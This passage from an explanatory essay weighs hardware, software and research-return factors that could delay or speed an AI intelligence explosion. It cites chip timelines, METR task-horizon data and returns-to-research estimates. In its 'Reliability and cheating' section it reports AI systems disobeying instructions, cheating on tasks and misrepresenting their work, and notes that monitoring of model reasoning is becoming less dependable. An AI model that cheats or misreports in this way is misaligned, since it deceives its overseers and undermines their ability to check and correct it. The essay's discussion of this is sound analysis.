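| Making and installing more chips of an existing design | 0.5 to 0.7 years | Delays the onset if training the first AI researchers takes more chips |
| New generation of chips | 2 years after the last one | Delays the onset if AI is too expensive on today's chips |
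| Lithography machine | 1 to 1.5 years from order | Caps the later pace |
| Chip factory | 3 to 5 years | Caps the later pace |
| Gas power plant | 3 to 7 years, including the wait for turbines | Delays the onset if training needs a larger site, then caps the pace |
| Grid connection for a new US power plant | About 5 years | Same as for a power plant |

The times for chips are based partly on Nvidia's record of a major generation every two years from 2020 to 2026. For chips of an existing design, Epoch AI assumes 12 weeks to make the logic dies (the parts that do the arithmetic) and 8 weeks for packaging and memory. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, took about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year.

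Factories are much slower to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. But existing factories for logic dies could in principle supply several times as many AI chips if packaging and memory production caught up and AI companies outbid phone makers. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. Phones and other products used the rest of the logic production.

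Lithography machines could then become the limit. The most advanced type uses extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes it. Longport, a brokerage's news site, reports the analyst Dylan Patel's view that ASML produces about 70 a year and would struggle to exceed 100 by the end of the decade. On those figures, annual production would grow by less than half, so most further growth in computing power would have to come from better chips or from taking machines from other uses.

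Electricity may be a tighter limit. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's late-2025 survey, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, expected the world's largest data centers to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030. If chips also double in energy efficiency every two to three years, these data centers could do roughly 10 to 20 times as much computing by then. If computing tripled every year, it would grow about 700-fold over the same period. AI computing could grow faster than total capacity by taking over capacity from other uses. OpenAI's plans also suggest that the forecast is too low, since the company expected to have more than 10 gigawatts by 2027. Developers can avoid some of the wait for power by generating it on site, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis, but local votes against data centers could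 lengthen the wait.

If software progress fades without new hardware, an intelligence explosion would also depend on the slower steps of building that hardware. Three rounds of building, at five years each, would delay the onset by about 15 years. That delay matters a great deal for forecasts of the 2030s, but it is only a tenth of the 150-year period.

### Physical limits

Jeff Hawkins, the computer designer who doubted that an explosion could happen, argued on the 2011 page that computers designing faster computers might speed up progress for a while, but that there are limits to how big and fast computers can be. He was right that there are limits. The best-known one is Landauer's limit, the least energy that an ordinary computer can use to erase one bit of information:

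$$E_{\min} = kT\ln 2 \approx 3 \times 10^{-21} \text{ joules at room temperature}$$

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature in kelvin. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chips could improve about 100-fold with the current kind of technology, and about a million-fold in total if designers could approach Landauer's limit. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might allow further improvement.

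At one doubling every two to three years, a 100-fold improvement would take 13 to 20 years and a million-fold improvement 40 to 60. A commenter on the 2011 page thought the efficiency trend could run for about 40 years before it reached physical limits, but expected it to break down earlier.

These limits mainly affect how far an explosion could go. They could also affect when it starts, but only if AI needs far more computation than current chips can supply at a reasonable price. In that case, it would be a serious obstacle if chips could improve only 100-fold. But if AI needs 38 petaflops, a 100-fold improvement would cut the power needed to run one mind to 300 watts.

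### AI that improves chips

In the chip-technology loop, AI designs a better chip, an existing factory makes it, and data centers use it to run more and better AI, which then works on the next design. Factories can start making a new design within weeks if it needs no new equipment. But a few new chips make little difference to the total. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that factories would take around a year to make as many chips as already exist. Developers could benefit sooner by giving the new chips to their most important projects. A change that requires new lithography machines takes longer, because ASML has to build them and chip makers have to install them.

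AI will probably take over this work later than software research. Much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside specialist companies, where AI developers can't easily collect it as training data. Testing an idea also often requires a physical experiment.

One commenter in 2011 doubted that fully automating chip design would add much, because designing a modern chip was already far beyond unaided humans and computers did a large part of the work. This would be a strong objection if most of the remaining time were spent on simulation and manufacturing. But if projects spend most of their time waiting for engineers to make decisions, automating those decisions could shorten the projects a lot, even if the decisions are a small part of the total computation.

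### Factories that build factories

In the chip-production loop, new chips and robots add to the workforce that builds the next factories, and each cycle takes years.

People can build chip factories without robots, and AI could direct their work. But the workforce would stay roughly the same size, so if it completed ten factories one year, it would complete about ten the next. Exponential growth in factories and their builders requires robots, because production then adds to the number of builders, and twice as many robots can build twice as much.

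Davidson and colleagues think chip production could expand about 100,000-fold, or nearly 17 doublings, using energy captured on Earth. If the robots and factories took two years to double, they would reach this limit in about 33 years, or 83 if they took five. Much faster growth may be possible, since fruit flies, brains included, can double in number in about a day. Making general-purpose chips is harder, so this shows only that fast copying is physically possible.

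Robots can do some repetitive jobs reliably, but none can yet do every task that a building site or a mine requires. Long jobs need extremely high reliability at each step. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 50-step job without help only 8% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish 95% of the time.

Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder after whom Moore's law is named, thought this kind of problem might be decisive. The 2011 page quotes him as saying that human development involved much more than intellect, such as the ability to manipulate one's fingers, and that "I don't see how machines are going to overcome that overall gap." lukeprog replied only that robotics was making strong progress too.

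A better answer to Moore's objection is that AI research needs very little physical manipulation. An AI can write code, run an experiment in a data center and read the results without touching anything. Chip design needs some laboratory work, which people can do under an AI's direction. The objection does apply to a self-expanding network of mines and factories, which a shortage of capable robots could hold back for years or decades. That shortage would delay the start of an intelligence explosion only if neither better software nor better chips were enough to set one off.

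### Could a hardware stage last a century?

Hardware would cause a century's delay only if almost every estimate is at its most pessimistic. If a human-level AI needs 10^21 operations a second and chips improve only another 100-fold, one mind would cost about $250 million and draw 8 megawatts. Ten thousand of them, roughly the number of people who work at the leading AI companies, would cost $2.5 trillion and need 79 gigawatts. The cost equals two and a half years of AI spending at the 2026 rate, and the power is less than experts expect the largest data centers to have in 2030. Running the minds would be possible within a few decades.

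Training them would be much harder. A person who learns for 30 years at 10^21 operations a second uses about 10^30 operations. If AI needs 100,000 times as many, as in the training example above, the total is 10^35, a million times the earlier figure of 10^29. Better chips would supply a factor of 100, and more chips or longer training would have to supply the remaining factor of 10,000. If the world's stock of chips grew by 10% a year, it would take 97 years to grow 10,000-fold.

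In theory, hardware could delay an intelligence explosion by a century, but only if AI needs as much computation as the highest estimate for the brain, learns far less efficiently than people do, and never gets much better in either respect. Chip production would also have to grow at a small fraction of its recent rate. The first condition already looks doubtful, because current models complete software tasks that take people hours while using far less than 10^21 operations a second.

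## Software: machines that can do AI research

Chips that could run millions of automated researchers are of little use without software that can do research. AI already assists researchers at leading companies, and the software stage ends when it can replace them. OpenAI has set one target for assisting researchers and another for replacing them. The first was an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company reached this target by September 2026. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) explains that the second target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would choose its own questions and run experiments with less supervision.

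### The 2011 milestones

The comments on lukeprog's page show what looked far off in November 2011. There, magfrump proposed a list of milestones but thought people had already achieved a few of them. Robots could cross rough ground and handle objects delicately. IBM's Watson, which had beaten champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that February, was a big step toward answering questions in ordinary language, and language models have since gone far beyond it.

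Most of the other milestones have followed, including programs that fix bugs. A test called SWE-bench gives a model a real codebase and bug report, then checks whether its fix passes the project's own tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of error in the company's systems. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same work.

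Magfrump also wanted a program that could learn chess without being told the rules, which DeepMind's MuZero did in 2019. Magfrump's examples of original and valuable work were automated proofs and perhaps music. Chan and colleagues describe an AI system that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conference.

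The simulated worm and practical robots look less complete than the other entries, but language models did not need a simulated worm, and AI research makes little use of robots.

Another commenter, djcb, suggested mathematics as a stepping stone, noting that no program could prove anything like Fermat's Last Theorem, which still took very smart humans. That theorem is no longer a fair test, because models can learn Andrew Wiles's proof from their training data. Unsolved problems are a better test, and AI has helped to solve some of them. In January 2026, for example, an AI-assisted proof settled problem 728 in a catalogue of problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős.

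djcb expected mathematical software to be much easier to build than AGI, so by that standard such proofs do not mean that AGI is close. Mathematics also has an advantage that most research lacks, which is that a computer can check a fully written-out proof.

### How much of the research AI does

A third commenter, Morendil, made fun of the idea that an AI would improve itself by finding the line in its code that sets its memory size and raising the number. Improving a modern AI takes ordinary research. Someone has to decide what to work on, design the experiment, build the code and data, run the training, analyse the results and share them with colleagues. AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of this work their systems do.

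By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits in January 2025. This figure counts only production code that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. Neither figure measures the value of each line or shows who decided to write it. A 2025 post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code with very little value.

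A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, analyzed the figure, and the discussion of Kwa's post includes a limiting case in which coding is instant. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of code still needs as much planning and review as before, instant coding could only double the amount of code, because planning and review would fill the whole day. An eightfold rise therefore means either that AI has also sped up the other work or that engineers now do much less of it per line.

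Staff surveys also have problems. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's newest model as without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

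A more direct measure of replacement is the share of research and development (R&D) work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But as a reader of Redwood Research's blog pointed out, having AI changes what work a company does. If people still do 100 units of work, and agents add 35 units of tidying up that nobody would otherwise have done, AI's share is 26% even though it has replaced no one. The remaining 74% is also probably harder to automate.

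In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent running time for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for less time than the people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the running time produces 3.1 times as much science. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power.

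The agents in the same data still depended on people. Over the previous six months, more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what they produced. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

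These are the companies' own figures, and outsiders can rarely check them. Anthropic gave METR access to extensive private data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's main conclusion was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own work was probably responsible for most of the increase. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of this on trust.

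### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

None of these shares reveals how much harder the remaining work is. METR's time horizon is an attempt to put easy and hard tasks on one scale, using the time that people need for them. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The method works like this:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, with a clear way to score success.
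2. People with the relevant expertise do the tasks, and METR records how long they take. It has to estimate the time for some of the longest ones.
3. AI models attempt the same tasks.
4. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time.
5. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.
6. METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates to find how fast they double.

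The curve in the fourth step has this form:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Here t is the time the task takes a human expert, h is the model's 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, meaning that it succeeded about half the time at well-specified tasks that would take an expert that long. This doesn't mean that it worked for 12 hours or could stand in for an employee for a day and a half. Its 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes. If the same curve holds at higher success rates, its 95% horizon was around five minutes.

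Horizons have grown quickly. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and a year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed an hour and a half. Claude Mythos Preview, which followed Opus 4.6, reached at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this much too low, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, though. METR had few very long tasks and had guessed how long some of them take humans, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

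For years the horizon doubled about every seven months, which is a little over threefold growth a year. Estimates of the recent doubling time are shorter. Anthropic puts it at about four months, and Chan and colleagues put it at about three. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's early-2026 update, estimates tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The change is unlikely to be a quirk of METR's tasks, because Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, also began growing almost twice as fast in 2024.

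### Months-long projects by 2028

Chan and colleagues extrapolate the recent trend and find that by mid-2028 AI could complete R&D projects lasting several months. The table repeats this calculation, starting from 12-hour tasks in February 2026 and counting three months of full-time work as 500 hours.

| Horizon doubles every | 50% horizon in June 2028 | Reaches three months of work |
|---|---|---|
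| 3 months | 7,700 hours (nearly four working years) | June 2027 |
| 4 months | 1,500 hours (nine working months) | November 2027 |
| 7 months | 190 hours (five working weeks) | March 2029 |

Mid-2028 is therefore a more cautious date than a three-month doubling time would imply. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or about two years if it doubles every seven.

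The pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons* expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, makes up a sizeable fraction of compute spending. Developers could expand this training very quickly while it was a small part of the total. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic problem that no measure of AI has a true scale, on which equal steps always mean equal improvements. Going from one month to two could be much harder or much easier than going from one hour to two, and a straight line through past data can't show which.

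The biggest gap is between performance on benchmarks and on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google released on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Office work often lacks the clear instructions and clear test of success that benchmark tasks have.

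A constant 33-fold gap would matter less than its size suggests, because it amounts to five doublings, which take 20 months at the recent pace and three years at the older one. Naam's stronger point is that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

By Naam's figures, that horizon is about 12 minutes. Reaching three months of work would take just over 11 more doublings. If each doubling took a year, AI would get there around 2038. For it to take until 2161, when the anonymous author's 150 years run out, each doubling would have to take 12 years.

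The 12-minute figure may also understate what the models can do. Some requests at work are impossible or too vague for anyone to fulfil, and if one in five were like that, no system could reach 80%. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic, which has released less data, is far ahead.

### Judgment

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that required judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

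One reason is that reinforcement learning works well when a computer can quickly check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, but is harder to apply to choosing a research direction. Success there may take a year to show, and people may disagree about whether it happened.

Anthropic has found more progress on smaller decisions. Its researchers picked 129 moments in real working sessions where a person had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude the session up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the person's or the model's next step was better. It chose the best model's step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

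The test favours the model because it uses only moments where the person had made a mistake. Anthropic therefore repeated it on 127 moments where the person had chosen well, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If good and bad choices were equally common, a model with these scores would beat the person about 42% of the time. Bad choices are probably less common than good ones, which would lower the figure.

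AI can do very well at research when people supply the question. In another Anthropic experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% meant matching the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and reached 97% after 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized commercial models.

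If models never learn to choose good problems, the stage as defined here never ends, and people keep directing ever larger teams of agents. Anthropic thinks progress would compound even then. Whether it would is a separate question from whether AI replaces human researchers, and depends on how much the remaining human work slows the rest.

There is some reason to expect models' judgment to improve. Chan and colleagues note that models are already better than experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas will work. AI companies also have records of thousands of their own experiments, including the failures, which they can use to train models to make such predictions and to test them. Models would learn more slowly from projects that take a year or more to show results. That could lengthen the stage by years, perhaps by a decade or two, but slow feedback alone would not add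 a century.

### Reliability and cheating

Some failures come from a lack of skill. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 could not solve some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. This weakness could disappear within a few years if the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps growing at anything like the recent rate.

AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. As long as they do, someone has to check their work, which limits how many people they can replace. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than people can read it. The company now also has an automated reviewer. Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website.

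Better models won't necessarily fix this, since a more capable system can also be better at hiding what it did. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that the company was becoming less able to rely on reading its models' reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Pachocki expected confidence in monitoring to become a growing bottleneck for AI progress. If so, the software stage could continue even after AI has the skill to do the research. Its length would then depend on how much unchecked work the companies were willing to accept.

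### Whether current methods are enough

One argument for a delay is that current methods will take AI most of the way to AGI and then stop producing progress. It is a version of an argument from 2011, when a commenter called DavidPlumpton suggested that the next 50 years of AI might look much like the previous 50, with faster computers and success on particular kinds of problem, but still no real idea of how to create an AGI. The first 15 of those years went differently, but the newer version could still be right.

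Anthropic treats it as a real possibility that more data and computing power won't give AI the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one. AI would then need a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, the network design behind all of today's leading models. Anthropic thinks such a stall is unlikely because everything it can measure has kept improving along the same kind of curve. It also argues that big ideas are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which it says Claude already does well.

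This is a good argument about most AI research, but progress would stall where that routine stopped working. The evidence is also weakest on judgment, so it is reasonable to assign some probability to a necessary breakthrough still being missing.

A missing breakthrough would not by itself imply a delay of 150 years. If ideas as important as the Transformer come along every five to ten years and AI needs two more of them, the stage would last another 10 to 20 years. If the chance of finding the missing ideas were 5% a year, the search would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting until 2161. It would be more likely than not to last that long only if the yearly chance stayed at about 0.5%, even though researchers would have far more computing power than before and AI that could already run most of their experiments.

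## Whether self-improvement would speed up or fade

AI that could do all of AI research would not guarantee an intelligence explosion, because each improvement might be harder to find than the one before. Antigonus, a commenter on lukeprog's page, illustrated this with IQs and also stated it generally, using f(x, y) for the time an intelligence of level x needs to build one of level y. An explosion requires f(x, x+1) to fall as x rises, so that each step up takes less time than the last.

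antigonus gave a formula in which a smarter designer reaches any given target sooner, but the steps still get longer:

$$f(x, y) = e^{y^2 - x^2}$$

If the unit is days, a machine at level 1 needs 20 days to build one at level 2. The level-2 machine needs 148 days to build one at level 3, which in turn needs three years to build one at level 4. The level-3 machine could build another level-2 machine in ten minutes, but that wouldn't bring level 4 any closer.

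Chalmers supported the idea of an explosion by pointing out that Alan Turing could design a basic computer, while an average person could not. antigonus replied that Turing was designing something less intelligent than himself. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objected that the example is also a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available.

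### Returns to research effort

Economists who study the question usually replace x with A, a measure of software quality. The simplest choice is efficiency, so that if A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. How fast A improves depends on the amount of research labour, E, and on how hard new ideas are to find:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,E^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here c is a constant, and λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same effort keeps producing the same percentage improvement. The higher β is, the more effort each further improvement takes.

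Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research labour is proportional to A. Substituting A for E gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{p}, \qquad p = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

The exponent p is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, or equivalently, whenever the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1. The philosopher Toby Ord uses r for the exponent itself in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026). The values of p and λ/β usually differ, but they cross 1 at the same point.

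| r and p | How A grows | Time for each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Slower than exponentially (as the square of time if p = ½) | Gets longer |
| Equal to 1 | Exponentially | Stays the same |
| Above 1 | Faster than exponentially, towards a vertical asymptote | Gets shorter |

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous one. So r above 1 is the same as antigonus's condition if each step is a doubling of A.

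### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Roughly speaking, r is the number of times output doubles for each doubling of research effort. They used the number of papers published each year as a proxy for effort, and measured output with earlier estimates of how fast each field's software had become more efficient.

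The central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, include values above and below 1.

Chan and colleagues calculated how quickly progress would accelerate if these central estimates were right. The estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β across the three fields, so each doubling of A would take 76% as long as the last. Recent software improvements have doubled the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling after full automation also takes 4.5 months, the second would take 3.4 and the third 2.6. Progress would be ten times as fast after 8.5 doublings, which would take about 17 months.

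The 17 months start at full automation, not today. The calculation leaves out the sudden increase in labour when millions of AI researchers join a few thousand people, which would make the first doublings faster. But it also assumes that r stays the same while software becomes more than 350 times as good, and that nothing else delays the work.

A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill consider this unrealistic, and hope the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone. The high value of λ makes little difference to the timing. If λ is 1 and r is unchanged, a tenfold speed-up takes 23 months.

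Whether r is above 1 matters much more. Counting papers about language models misses ideas from elsewhere, such as the Transformer's residual connections, which draw heavily on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by combining OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025, which gave an r of about 0.96. This estimate could be too low, because academic research also contributed and its inputs probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's.

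Chan and colleagues describe a bias in the other direction. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, and some software improvements depended on it. The Transformer, for example, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. If the stock of chips stopped growing, r would be lower than estimates based on the historical data.

An intelligence explosion could still happen if r is below 1. Progress would gradually slow after full automation, but it could be very fast to begin with. Suppose that automation multiplies research labour by 1,000, that λ is only 0.3 and that β is 0.4, so r is 0.75. Progress immediately becomes eight times as fast, and each doubling then takes 7% longer than the one before. The first 12 doublings still take only about ten months, compared with four and a half years at the recent rate. This example assumes that there are enough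 chips for all the experiments.

Efficiency is also only part of what people mean by intelligence. Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little impact. Ord calls the growth in these equations a labour explosion and treats it as a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. Nobody has a good way to convert intelligence into a number of researchers. If one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones can, the estimates of r are too low. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so using intelligence to measure output could lower the estimates.

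### Generation time

When p is above 1, A reaches infinity on a definite date in the equation. In one version that Bostrom used, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Nobody expects intelligence to become literally infinite. Ord showed that the result depends on treating self-improvement as continuous, when in practice an AI has to finish one improvement before the improved version can start on the next.

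The time for one round of this loop is the generation time. Ord proved that growth can reach a vertical asymptote only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and if the improvements add up without limit. The first condition requires the generation time to approach zero, and to do so quickly. If the rounds take a year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total is

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \cdots = 2 \text{ years}$$

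Infinitely many rounds fit into two years, so A would reach infinity even if each round added only a fixed amount. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had a similar idea in 1985. If computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and the researchers run on computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one and the one after that takes six months. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) describes this as the most compelling argument for a singularity.

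Now suppose that no round can take less than three months. The first three rounds take a year and nine months, and after that there are four rounds a year. If each round doubles A, then A grows 16-fold a year. If the rounds bring larger and larger improvements, growth can be faster than any exponential, but A is still finite on every date.

Growth without an asymptote can still be extremely fast. If successive rounds of self-improvement take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time has no limit, so there is no asymptote, but about 12,000 rounds would fit into the first ten years.

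The fastest real self-improvement loops, such as an AI rewriting the software tools it works with, take seconds. Ord expects these loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same. Loops that involve training a leading model are slower, since training can take three months or more, and those that involve new generations of chips are among the slowest.

Developers can reduce the wait by continuing to improve a model they have already trained, or by using more efficient methods to reach the same ability in a shorter run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considered AI systems that make each successor faster to train. Nobody knows how far these methods can go. But an intelligence explosion could happen even if each cycle always took three months. If each new model were as big an advance as developers now make in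 18 months, four models a year would bring six years of progress at today's pace.

Ord thinks an explosion could well go through several phases. Progress would start at the pace of human research and speed up as AI shortened each round of improvement. Once the rounds could get no shorter, progress would become exponential at a much faster rate, and eventually it would level off. An observer could not tell from growth rates alone whether a vertical asymptote was coming. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% can continue in that pattern forever without reaching infinity, even though it looks as if it is heading there. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

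### Sandberg's list

In 2011, the futurist Anders Sandberg asked an email list what would most limit how fast intelligence could amplify itself, and suggested seven possibilities: economic growth, investment, gathering empirical information, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth, and speed-of-light delays. Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011) that none of these was likely to stop an AI that understood its own design from becoming 100 to 1,000 times as capable as a human.

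To answer concerns about bandwidth and the speed of light, they compared electronic systems with the brain. Neurons exchange signals about once a millisecond, so an electronic system with a similar design could run about 1,000 times faster before either limit became serious. If the software proved too complex to improve, the AI could move to faster hardware instead. If the AI needed supercomputers, there would be few copies at first, which would slow the early stages, but the number would grow as hardware got cheaper.

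They expected governments and companies to invest heavily once a working system was in sight, and thought the low investment of the time was too unstable to last. They were right, and investment is now enormous even though no company yet has the fully capable AI they described.

They were less convincing on experiments. They observed that laboratories complained about the cost and scarcity of scientists, not about how slowly nature works. It would be a strange coincidence if research had reached the limits on scientists and experiments at once, so they concluded that the limit on experiments was still some way off. This was reasonable for the laboratories of 2011, but AI companies now divide their research budgets differently. Ho and Whitfill guess that 59% to 75% goes to computing power and the rest to people.

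Loosemore and Goertzel also defined an explosion loosely. They would count a climb to 1,000 times the human level even if it took a century. That climb requires about ten doublings, or one every ten years, so their argument could hold even if AI never compressed years of progress into months.

### Computing power for experiments

If AI multiplied a company's researchers by 1,000 but its stock of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have a thousandth of the computing power for experiments. To find out how much this would matter, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research labour can replace computing power. If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, for example through better designs. If σ is below 1, extra researchers eventually have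 to wait for chips.

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time, and the size of the companies' shift in spending towards computing gives an estimate of σ.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways and got opposite answers. One version assumes that raw computing power is what researchers need. It gives a σ of 2.58, so labour can readily replace computing power, and a software explosion is possible if r is above 1.

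The other version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest models. Models have grown so fast that these experiments have become more expensive relative to wages. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour can't replace these experiments at all. Software alone could then cause an explosion only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. If that were true, human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

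The data are too limited to show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they used a ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training every year. This assumption particularly weakens the second version, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The first version also has problems, since its estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently.

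If σ is exactly 1, progress depends partly on each input. Ho and Whitfill find that if computing power makes up two-thirds of research spending, r falls to a third of its value. Their central estimates of r drop from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, so progress would fade.

Progress could still jump before it faded. Tom Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a standard formula in which σ is about 0.83. At that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast, so a year of progress would take about 12 days. But the maximum falls steeply at lower values of σ, which mean that labour and computing are harder to substitute for each other. If both inputs have equal weight in the formula, unlimited labour could achieve at most a fourfold speed-up when σ is 0.67 and a doubling when it is 0.5.

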